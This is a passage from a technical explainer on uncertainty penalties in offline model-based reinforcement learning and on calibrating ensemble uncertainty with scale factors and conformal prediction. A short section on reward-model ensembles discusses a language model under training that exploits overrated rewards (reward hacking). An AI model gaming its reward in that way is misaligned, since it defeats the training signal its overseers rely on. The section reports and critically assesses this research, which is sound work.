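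Yu and colleagues used the true prediction error as a penalty to show the best their approach could do. On halfcheetah-jump, however, the maximum predicted standard deviation led to a return 198 higher, a difference of about 2.4 standard errors. The maximum cannot estimate the error better than the error itself, so if this difference is real, accuracy does not fully explain the maximum's success. The chosen λ may have suited the scale of one penalty better than the other, or penalising the maximum may have discouraged something harmful besides model error.

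On these two tasks, the simulated rollouts also departed from the theory by using random actions instead of the policy's own, because this gave better results. The tasks are therefore a weak test of what happens when a policy steers its rollouts towards the model's mistakes.

The penalty's benefit has limits. When Yu and colleagues changed the angle in the ant-angle task to 60 degrees, the average return was 840.5, less than half that of the best recorded trajectory. At 90 degrees, the average return was negative.

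### The same score with other settings

MOPO beat MBPO on eleven of twelve standard datasets. Across all twelve, MOPO averaged 36.7 and MBPO 23.5, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The exception was the medium-expert dataset for Hopper, which combines records from a fully trained policy with records from a weaker one. MOPO scored 23.7 ± 6.0 there and MBPO scored 56.0 ± 34.5, while a policy that copied the recorded actions scored 111.9.

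In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu and colleagues worked on the same task. They first reproduced the low score with the original settings, then ran an automatic search for better ones. The search kept the maximum predicted standard deviation as the penalty and changed everything else.

| | Original settings | Settings found by the search |
|---|---|---|
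| Members used for the score | 7 | 12 |
| Weight λ | 1 | 39.08 |
| Rollout length | 5 | 43 |
| Score on Hopper medium-expert | 24.9 ± 5.5 | 105.8 ± 1.2 |

Judged by its first result alone, the maximum predicted standard deviation would have looked like a failure on this dataset. The search changed all three settings together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered most.

For each of the twelve datasets, the search also selected one of six uncertainty estimates. It selected the maximum predicted standard deviation for three datasets, the total ensemble standard deviation for six and the total ensemble variance for three. The average score across the datasets rose from 34.2 to 65.2.

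The search chose the total on nine datasets and the maximum on three, but this is weak evidence for the total because the list of options included two forms of the total and only one of the maximum. Picking at random among those three options would choose the total at least nine times out of twelve about 39% of the time. The three datasets where the search chose the maximum also include some of its best results, with scores of 104.2, 90.8 and 105.8. The total's higher correlation with error is better evidence in its favour.

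Lu and colleagues also tried a single configuration on every dataset, using the total ensemble standard deviation, rollouts of 20 steps and a λ adjusted automatically during training. It averaged 49.0, 43% above their own implementation of MOPO, which had separate settings for each dataset. This result is more relevant to someone who cannot tune, but the rollout length changed along with the uncertainty estimate, so the gain cannot be attributed to the estimate alone.

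Returns are weak evidence about the quality of an uncertainty score. A policy can do badly despite a good score if λ is too small or the rollouts are too short, and it can do well with a poor one if the penalty is hardly needed. Papers also differ in other ways, such as the version of the data they use. For example, Ni and colleagues list a benchmark score of 81.6 for MOPO on Hopper medium-expert, using a later version of the data.

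Most published settings also depend on information that an offline user would not have. Yu and colleagues tried several combinations of λ and rollout length and reported the best final performance. Ni and colleagues say they tuned on returns in the true environment, and call this common practice. Someone with only a fixed dataset and a real robot cannot test dozens of policies to find the right λ.

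### Why optimisation finds the errors that the score misses

Suppose a thousand possible behaviours all earn a true reward of 1 per step, and the model overestimates the reward of a hundred of them by 1. The score is high for 95 of those hundred and low for all the other behaviours. Choosing a behaviour at random would hit an undetected error once in 200 tries on average. Training, however, selects the behaviour with the highest penalised reward, so it will always end on one of the five undetected errors, which are tied for first place.

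A larger λ would not help, because all five have low scores. Rescaling the score on held-out records would not help either. Yet this score would do very well in an ordinary test of error detection, with an area under the curve of 0.975, higher than that of any score in Lu and colleagues' tests.

The effect is more gradual with a continuous score. Suppose all behaviours have the same true reward, the model's overestimates are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and the score correlates with them at 0.8. At the best λ, the penalty removes the part of the overestimate that the score predicts, leaving a remainder with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6$. The table gives the expected overestimate for the behaviour that looks best.

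| Behaviours compared | Without a penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.3 |

The penalty reduces the overestimate by 40% in both rows. But a search through 10,000 behaviours with the penalty still produces nearly as large an overestimate as a search through 100 without it. The figures are only illustrative, because real scores estimate the size of an error but not its direction.

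A test on recorded data therefore overestimates how well a score will perform during training. The fall in correlation on HalfCheetah's exploitative rollouts is consistent with this. Those policies had trained without a penalty, and training with one would be a harder test because it would select for errors that the score misses.

### Acting on the value function

MOPO trains its policy with the help of a *value function* $Q(s,a)$, a network that predicts the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Each update moves the prediction towards a target that combines the next reward with the network's own prediction for the next state:

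$$Q(s,a)\ \leftarrow\ r+\gamma\,Q\big(s',\pi(s')\big).$$

Penalising $r$ is one way to make this target more cautious. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) found in *COMBO* that uncertainty estimates were inaccurate and led to poor performance in some settings. Their method trains the value function on recorded and simulated data together, without an uncertainty score, and adds a term that lowers the values of simulated states and actions outside the range of the dataset.

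COMBO scored 111.1 on Hopper medium-expert, where MOPO had scored 23.7, and averaged 64.1 over the twelve datasets. But the penalties that Lu and colleagues tuned averaged 65.2 on the same datasets, so the original gap may have come from MOPO's settings and isn't decisive evidence against uncertainty scores. Lu and colleagues point out that differences in code or a weakness in the penalty framework could also have caused the gap.

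MOBILE, which Sun and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps the uncertainty penalty but measures uncertainty in the value targets. According to *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir, 2024), it draws several possible next states from the model, computes the target $r+\gamma Q$ for each, and uses the variance of those targets as the penalty.

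A penalty on the spread in value across the predicted next states weights each error by its effect on future reward. Suppose the model's standard deviation is 0.5 for a joint's speed and 0.05 for the robot's tilt, and the value changes by 1 per unit of speed and by 100 per unit of tilt. The vector of the two standard deviations has length 0.502, nearly all of it from the speed. But the speed contributes a spread of only 0.5 to the value, while the tilt contributes 5. However, the penalty relies on a learned estimate of value. If the value network wrongly predicts the same value for every next state, the penalty is zero.

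MOBILE draws only ten next states, so its variance estimate is imprecise. Instead of sampling, Akgül and colleagues approximate how the mean and variance of the next state pass through each layer of the value network. They report faster training with about the same final performance. Like MOPO's proof, the theory they build on assumes that the penalty is large enough to cover the error in the target, though it allows a small probability of failure.

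Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, also build caution into the target, without subtracting a score. For each state and action, they take the members whose predicted next states have the lowest values and average those values, giving the lowest the most weight. If three members predict next states worth 10, 12 and 20, the ordinary average is 14. Averaging only the lowest two, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27, gives 10.5.

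The target is reduced only if the members predict next states with different values. If all three predict next states worth 14, the target uses 14 even if they are wrong. The guarantee here assumes that the true dynamics are very likely to be among the ensemble's models. Lin and colleagues consider this easy to satisfy when the data cover enough of the environment. But the members may share errors, for example by extrapolating in the same way, which is a reason to doubt the assumption.

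### Failure with a perfect model

Offline model-based methods that penalise uncertainty can fail even when the model is perfect. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the learned model with the true dynamics and left everything else the same. The uncertainty was then zero, so the penalties disappeared and the methods that use them became identical. This shared procedure failed completely on most of the environments.

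Sims and colleagues trace the failure to short rollouts. Suppose a robot can move at most one unit per step along a line, every recorded state is at position 0, and rollouts last two steps. The robot can reach position 2 only at the end of a rollout. Training uses position 2's value in the target for position 1 but never updates position 2's value, because no rollout continues from there.

The value at position 2 is then whatever the network predicts. If it predicts 50 when the true value is 1, the target for moving right from position 1 is the reward plus $0.99\times50=49.5$, and the policy learns to move right. A single network stores all the values, so raising the value at position 1 can also raise it at position 2, which increases the next target further. Sims and colleagues call position 2 an *edge-of-reach state*, a state that rollouts can reach only in their last step, whatever the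 policy.

They checked whether exaggerated rewards could explain the problem instead. On the medium-expert data for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, the values grew exponentially when training used no penalty. Rewards in the rollouts would have had to be around $10^8$ to produce values that large. The rewards stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, they would add up to less than 1,000.

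On this account, the penalty works mainly because uncertainty tends to be high at the edge of the rollouts, far from the recorded states. The penalty lowers rewards on the way to that edge, which keeps the policy from seeking high values that training never corrects. This might explain how penalising the maximum predicted standard deviation could give a higher return on halfcheetah-jump than penalising the true prediction error. A true-error penalty is small wherever the model is accurate, even if the value there has never been trained.

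The account also implies that a better model can produce a worse policy. Sims and colleagues blended the learned model's predictions with the true ones on Walker2d medium-expert, and MOPO failed as the model became more accurate. They recommend making the value function pessimistic, so the protection doesn't depend on the model being wrong.

Their results show that the benefit of a penalty on these benchmarks cannot all come from correcting model error, but they do not show that model error is harmless. A model might predict that a robot stays upright in a gait that would make it fall, and the policy would then collect ordinary rewards for longer than it could in reality. Lu and colleagues found policies whose return in the model was far above their true return. Both problems can occur in the same training run.

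### Longer rollouts without a penalty

Ni and colleagues argue that long rollouts can replace the penalty. After $H$ simulated steps, the target for the starting state contains $H$ rewards from the model and one predicted value weighted by $\gamma^H$. With a discount factor of 0.99, that weight is 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.65 after 43 and 0.006 after 512. A badly overestimated value at the end of a long rollout therefore has little effect on the target. This may be why Lu and colleagues' search found such a long rollout for Hopper medium-expert.

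Longer rollouts accumulate more model error. To limit this error, Ni and colleagues stop a rollout when the members' disagreement exceeds the highest disagreement on the recorded data. They use 100 members, keep the same member for a whole rollout, and give the policy a memory so that it can adapt to the real environment. In most tasks, a quarter of the rollouts lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task.

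Lower cut-offs gave much worse results. With the cut-off at the highest recorded disagreement, the average score on twelve D4RL datasets was 80.1. Stopping at the 99th percentile of the recorded values reduced it to 45.1, and stopping at the 90th reduced it to 22.5. The predicted values in the failed runs were far above the actual returns, as one would expect from short rollouts without a penalty.

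Ni and colleagues then added a penalty on disagreement and left the other settings unchanged. They divided the disagreement by its average on the recorded data, so a λ of 1 subtracts 1 from the reward at a step with average disagreement.

| λ | Average score on twelve D4RL datasets |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 |
| 1 | 73.1 |
| 5 | 57.4 |

On average, a small penalty made no difference to the score and a large one lowered it. But on some datasets the gains were large. A penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8 on the medium dataset for Hopper, and from 24.5 to 48.2 on the random dataset. The comparison also favours training without a penalty (λ = 0), because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for it.

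The two-option choice used to test disagreement also shows when caution reduces reward. With a large enough penalty weight λ, the agent always takes the recorded option, even if the other gives a higher reward. An agent without the penalty briefly tries the unknown option and then settles on the better one. Compared with the penalised agent, it gets slightly less reward when the recorded option is best and much more when it is not. Trying the unknown option is acceptable in a simulated game of chance, but one bad trial on a real robot could cause damage.

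The unpenalised method had the best average score on seven of 33 datasets. It was among the best on five of seven datasets with medium quality and moderate coverage, but on only three of fifteen with narrow coverage. The best cautious method averaged 83.6 on the twelve D4RL datasets. These results show that a penalty is not always necessary, but not that it is generally a mistake.

Stopping a rollout also depends on the uncertainty score. If the ensemble members agree on a wrong prediction, the rollout continues and the policy learns from that prediction. Yu and colleagues point out that a penalty, unlike stopping, lets a policy pass through a few uncertain states and return to familiar ones.

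*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (Zymla, Thiele and Pitz, 2026) uses disagreement earlier, to shorten rollouts while the dynamics model itself is training. The model predicts up to 32 steps ahead on recorded ANYmal D trajectories, and each rollout stops once disagreement passes a fixed threshold. Rollouts are short early in training and lengthen as the ensemble members come to agree. The table gives the average error of the trained models over three runs.

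| Training rollouts | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Total rollout steps in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
| Always 8 steps after warm-up | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
| Stopped by disagreement | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

Stopping by disagreement needed 72% fewer steps than always predicting 32 steps ahead. A fixed length of 8 gives most of the same reduction and was more accurate over 32 steps. Stopping by disagreement did better in the 160-step forecasts, which matter more for training a policy on long rollouts.

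A missed error is less dangerous in this use, because the loss compares each rollout with a recorded trajectory and corrects the mistake, and because no policy is being optimised towards places where the members wrongly agree. Zymla and colleagues still penalise disagreement when training a policy, and report that in simulation the penalty closed the gap between the return in the model and the return on the simulated robot.

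### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models face a similar selection problem when they train against *reward models*, networks that learn from human preferences to score answers. Averaging several reward models and watching their disagreement can expose an answer that only some of them overrate, but training can still favour an answer that all of them overrate. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on mathematics questions against the average of three reward models. They started from three versions of the language model, which earlier training had held more or less tightly to a reference model. The more tightly held versions had higher average disagreement (1.80, 2.03 and 2.09) and scored higher on the paper's measure of damage from exploiting the reward (31.1, 43.0 and 145.8). This is weak evidence, since three values would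 fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The measure of damage is also doubtful. It is meant to capture how much faster the reward models' scores grew than the true accuracy, but for most of the training they grew more slowly, which Sahoo and colleagues still interpret as overestimation.

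## Rescaling the number and setting error bounds

An engineer can improve an ensemble's uncertainty score after training without changing any network. Each method compares the score with errors on held-out records, then raises or lowers it accordingly. The simplest method needs only a few dozen records, while others need more data or data from a new policy.

### One scale factor

The least effort goes into multiplying every stated standard deviation by one constant. For errors $e_i$ and stated standard deviations $\sigma_i$ on $n$ held-out records, the constant is

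$$s=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\frac{e_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}}.$$

This constant also gives the held-out outcomes the highest Gaussian likelihood. If $m$ is the average squared ratio, the part of the loss that depends on $s$ is $\log s+m/(2s^2)$, which is lowest at $s^2=m$.

| Stated standard deviation | Error | Ratio | Corrected standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
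| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The squared ratios add up to 16, so their average is 4 and the factor is 2. The corrected values have the right size on average, but the second input still ranks below the third, even though the second input's error was more than twice as large. The last input contributes 9 of the 16, so a few large errors can determine the factor. With Gaussian errors and 50 independent records, the factor's standard error is about 10%.

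Tangsali and colleagues fitted one factor for each of four predicted quantities, using 100 fastback cars kept out of the tests. The ensemble's factors were between 2.6 and 3.4 and raised the coverage of its 95% interval on other fastbacks from 68% to 95%. Coverage was also 95% on estate cars, although the ensemble's disagreement about pressure had grown much less than its pressure error. The coverage figure averages all four quantities, and the relative errors in the other three rose by only 5% to 13%.

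A factor can also fail badly on new inputs. In the same study, two other kinds of network predicted air flow over wings. The researchers fitted the factors at angles between wing and air within the range of the training data, then applied them outside it. For a network with a Gaussian process as its last layer, the errors at these new angles were 4.7 times as large as the corrected standard deviations.

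Singh found that the ANYmal D model needs a different factor for each forecast length. The disagreement had to be multiplied by 6.6 at one step and by 42 over 368 steps to bring the coverage of one standard deviation to 68%. Singh fitted a factor for each length on nine recorded episodes and tested it on the tenth. Coverage was then within ten percentage points of 68% at every length, but the model may have trained on those episodes. For models tested on episodes they had never seen, the factors gave acceptable coverage in only 72 of 180 checks. Pooled coverage at 100 steps was still 67%, because intervals that were too wide in some checks offset intervals that were too narrow in others.

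Noise needs separate treatment when the score is disagreement. Suppose the misfit is typically twice the disagreement, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. At two inputs with disagreements of 0.1 and 0.4, the typical outcome errors are 0.54 and 0.94. Fitting a single factor to these errors gives 4.2. The rescaled disagreements are then 0.42 and 1.66, too small at the first input and too large at the second. If the engineer knows the noise variance, subtracting it from the squared errors before fitting recovers the factor of 2. Multiplying the disagreement by 2 gives the typical misfit, and adding the noise variance to the square of that misfit gives the square of the typical outcome error.

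### Recalibration curves

A *recalibration curve* plots observed coverage against stated coverage. To draw it, the engineer computes intervals at many stated levels and counts the held-out outcomes that fall inside each. Singh cites Kuleshov and colleagues (2018) on recalibrating regression models and Malik and colleagues (2019) on recalibrating a dynamics model. The table gives the curve for Gaussian errors that are twice as large as stated.

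| Stated coverage | Observed coverage |
|---|---|
| 50% | 26% |
| 68% | 38% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

To get an interval that covers 90% of outcomes, one finds the predicted interval whose observed coverage in the table is 90%, which is the network's 99.9% interval. Multiplying the predicted standard deviation by 2 would give the same interval here. The curve is more useful than a scale factor when the errors are not Gaussian, because it can widen the 95% interval without changing the 68% one. After Singh's correction, one standard deviation had about the right coverage on the ANYmal D model, but two standard deviations covered only 84% of the errors over 100 steps, against the 95% expected, because very large errors were too common.

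Fitting the extremes of the curve takes a lot of data, since a 99% interval fitted on 200 records depends on the two largest errors. The curve is also the same for every input, so with Gaussian predictions, setting a target coverage multiplies every standard deviation by the same constant and again leaves the ranking unchanged.

### Split conformal prediction

*Split conformal prediction* replaces the assumption of a Gaussian shape with a count. It works with any positive score, including the maximum predicted standard deviation:

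1. Train the ensemble, and set aside 99 records that play no part in training.
2. For each of these *calibration* records, divide the absolute error of the ensemble mean by the score.
3. Sort the 99 ratios and take the 90th smallest, $\hat q$.
4. At a new input with score $u$, predict the interval $\bar\mu\pm\hat q\,u$.

If $\hat q$ is 3.2 and the new score is 0.5, the interval extends 1.6 to either side of the mean. For coverage $1-\alpha$ with $n$ records, *Scaling-Score Conformal Prediction for Multi-Target Regression* (2026) gives the position of $\hat q$ among the sorted ratios as $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up. For 90% coverage with 100 records, $\hat q$ is the 91st ratio. With fewer than nine records, no finite interval can guarantee 90% coverage.

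The proof assumes only that the calibration records and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. If there are no ties, the new ratio is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the ratios are sorted. It is no larger than $\hat q$ exactly when it is among the 90 smallest, so the interval contains the new outcome with 90% probability. This argument does not depend on the quality of the network, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the guarantee holds even for an extremely poor model and a small sample.

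The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new inputs. With 99 independent records, the coverage of a particular set has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so an unlucky set may give 85%. With 999 records, the standard deviation is about 1 point. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) is about this variation.

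Neighbouring steps of a rollout resemble each other, so Singh treats whole episodes as the exchangeable units. One way is to keep only the largest ratio from each episode. With nine episodes, the largest of the nine ratios then gives intervals that contain every step of a new episode with 90% probability. These intervals can be very wide.

The guarantee also averages over inputs, so coverage can be much lower on hard inputs. In an example from *Marginally Useful* (2026), a band of constant width covers 90% of outcomes overall, but nearly all where the noise is small and far fewer than 90% where it is large. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can guarantee coverage at each input without assumptions about the distribution.

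Dividing by the score can make coverage more even, but only if the score rises with the error. Where the members agree and are wrong, the ratio of error to score is very large, as in the cubic example, where it was 14 at $x=6$. If a few calibration records had such ratios, $\hat q$ would hardly change and the intervals would miss the true values at similar inputs. If more than a tenth did, $\hat q$ would rise to about 14 and every interval would become very wide, including those at inputs the ensemble predicts well.

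A conformal bound is therefore weaker than what MOPO's proof requires. One error in ten may exceed the bound, and those errors may all lie in the same region, where training can lead the policy.

### Calibration data from an old policy

A new policy changes which states and actions are common, so the intervals can fail even if the robot and the model stay the same.

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured this on a model that predicts a compressed version of the next camera image from a robot arm. Across 192 recorded steps, the model's errors were larger for larger movements. They drew calibration sets that favoured small movements and test sets that favoured large ones. The first column of the table gives the total variation between the calibration and test distributions, and the intended coverage is 90%.

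| Size of the shift | Ordinary coverage | Weighted coverage | Effective calibration records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 25% | 81.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 46% | 69.0% | 91.8% | 175 |
| 64% | 55.0% | 90.9% | 73 |

The third column uses *weighted conformal prediction*. Each calibration record's weight $w$ is the probability of its state and action under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. The software sorts the errors from smallest to largest and selects the one at which the running sum of weights reaches 90% of the total. The total includes the new input's own weight, as if its error were infinite. With 99 records and equal weights, this again selects the 90th error.

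Weighting the calibration records reduces the effective sample size, which Mittal and Gupta measure as $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$. Suppose 80 of 100 calibration records are slow movements and 20 are fast, and the new policy reverses these proportions. Slow records get a weight of 0.25 and fast ones a weight of 4, so the 100 records are equivalent to only about 31 equally weighted ones. At the strongest shift, capping the weights at 5 raised the effective sample size from 73 to 125, but coverage fell to 83.8% because the capped weights no longer matched the new policy.

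In practice the engineer has to estimate the weights. Mittal and Gupta trained a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and converted its probabilities into weights. They prove that coverage falls short of the target by at most the total variation between the new distribution and the one that the estimated weights imply. In their experiment this was under 1%, but the task was easy because the classifier received the one feature that defined the shift and its formula could represent the true weights exactly. A real robot's state has many more features. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) attributes the limited use of these methods to the difficulty of estimating such ratios in high dimensions.

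Weighting also requires the old data to contain everything the new policy does. For example, if the recorded data show a robot walking but never running, reweighting them can't represent running.

Mittal and Gupta calibrated the raw error, without dividing it by an uncertainty score. If they had divided it by a score exactly proportional to the errors, the ratios would have had the same distribution for small and large movements, and the change in how often each occurred would not have affected the calibration. A good score therefore gives some protection when the policy changes. But disagreement often grows too little on unfamiliar inputs, and optimisation steers the policy towards the inputs where this happens.

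Recalibrating on fresh data from the new policy avoids the problem of weights. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) recommends recalibrating on a new dataset whenever the inputs or the frequencies of the outcomes shift. For a robot, this means running the finished policy on the real machine for at least nine episodes. The method is then no longer purely offline, and the episodes may be dangerous if the policy is bad. The new bound applies only to that policy, so another round of training requires another set of episodes.

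Adaptive conformal prediction updates the threshold while the system runs. In Gibbs and Candès's version, with a target miss rate of 10% and a step size of 0.1, each miss raises the threshold by 0.09 and each success lowers it by 0.01, so the threshold holds steady when one outcome in ten is a miss. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) applies adaptive conformal prediction to a safety constraint on a controller. The method needs the true outcome after each prediction, so it can be used on a running robot but not in a rollout inside a model.

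### UNIQ

*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) uses conformal prediction to decide how cautious an offline method should be in each state. The method has no dynamics model and extends Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), which learns values from recorded actions only. IQL values a state by an *expectile* of the recorded actions' values, a kind of average that gives weight $\tau$ to values above it and $1-\tau$ to values below. At $\tau=0.5$ this is the mean, and at $\tau=0.9$ it is close to the values of the best recorded actions.

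UNIQ trains three value networks and measures their disagreement $\sigma(s)$. On a held-out fifth of the data, it computes the *Bellman residual*, the gap between the value of a state and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

$$\big|\,r+\gamma \bar V(s')-\bar V(s)\,\big|.$$

It then divides the disagreement by the 90th percentile $\hat q$ of these residuals. $\tau$ is about 0.9 where the result is near 0, 0.7 where it is 1, and about 0.5 where it is 2 or more. UNIQ can also subtract $\kappa\sigma(s)$ from the value in the training target.

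The conformal guarantee covers the residuals, not the disagreement. Suppose the three networks' values are offset from their average by −10, 0 and 10 in every state, and the average has no residual. The disagreement is then 8.2 in every state and $\hat q$ is zero, so every state looks extremely uncertain. Dividing the residuals by the disagreement before taking the percentile would have given a valid conformal bound on the residual. Upadhyay acknowledges that $\hat q$ is a global rescaling and gives no guarantee for individual states.

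Even a valid bound on the residual would only loosely constrain the error in the value. If every value is 100 too high and the discount factor is 0.99, the residual changes by only 1. The subtracted penalty $\kappa\sigma(s)$ does not depend on $\hat q$, so the conformal step affects only $\tau$.

UNIQ averaged 85.2 on nine D4RL datasets over three seeds. The published averages are 81.6 for IQL and 92.9 for EDAC, which uses a much larger ensemble of value networks. The gain over IQL may be real, but the ablations, which cover four datasets with one seed each, do not show that it comes from the conformal step.

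| Version | Hopper medium-replay | Average of four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, κ chosen for each dataset | 59.3 | 59.4 |
| With conformal scaling, κ = 1 | 13.7 | 48.0 |
| Without conformal scaling, κ = 1 | 16.1 | 45.2 |
| One network, so no disagreement | 57.1 | 59.1 |

Upadhyay compares the first row with the third and concludes that the scaling is critical on Hopper medium-replay. But the full method used κ = 0 on that dataset. At κ = 1, the score was slightly lower with the scaling than without it. The average was 2.8 higher with the scaling, which is too little to mean much with one seed. Two runs with apparently identical settings differed by 7.8 on Walker2d medium. A single network, for which the disagreement is always zero, did almost as well as the full method.

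### Maximum, multiple or quantile

Taking the maximum over members, scaling up the total ensemble standard deviation and using a conformal quantile all make an estimate more cautious. The engineer can control the degree of caution directly by choosing a multiple of the total, but not by taking the maximum, which depends on the number of members and how much their variances differ. Two standard deviations cover 95% of outcomes if the errors are Gaussian, and at least 75% whatever their shape, provided the standard deviation is right. With a conformal quantile, the engineer sets the multiple from data, which also corrects a standard deviation that is too large or too small.

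Calibration multiplies a score by a quantile, so it cannot restore information that the score leaves out. In the earlier example, three members predict means of −1, 0 and 1 with standard deviations of 0.1. Suppose held-out data give a quantile of 2 for both the total standard deviation and the maximum predicted standard deviation. The total then gives an interval of ±1.6 around the ensemble mean, while the maximum gives ±0.2, which excludes the means of two of the three members.

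In a reward penalty, rescaling the score by a single quantile has an effect that tuning λ could also achieve. It is still useful because a λ chosen for one score or dataset is more likely to suit another once both scores are on the scale of the errors. Rescaling matters more when someone needs an error in real units, for instance to stop a rollout when a joint's position may be off by more than 0.1 radians.

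The total ensemble standard deviation is the better default because it responds to disagreement between members. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* also found that it ranked errors slightly better. The maximum is worth trying when only some members' variances collapse.

### Choosing a score and a repair

| Situation | Score | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Known noise | Disagreement for misfit; add the noise variance for outcome error | One factor, fitted after subtracting the noise variance from the squared errors |
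| Little held-out data | Total ensemble standard deviation | One factor; a 90% conformal bound needs at least nine independent records or episodes |
| Shifted inputs | Total ensemble standard deviation, with disagreement as a warning of the shift | Weighted conformal prediction if the old data include such inputs, otherwise fresh data |
| Inputs chosen by an optimised policy | Total ensemble standard deviation as a penalty, with a tuned λ | Fresh episodes from the finished policy, repeated after each round of training |
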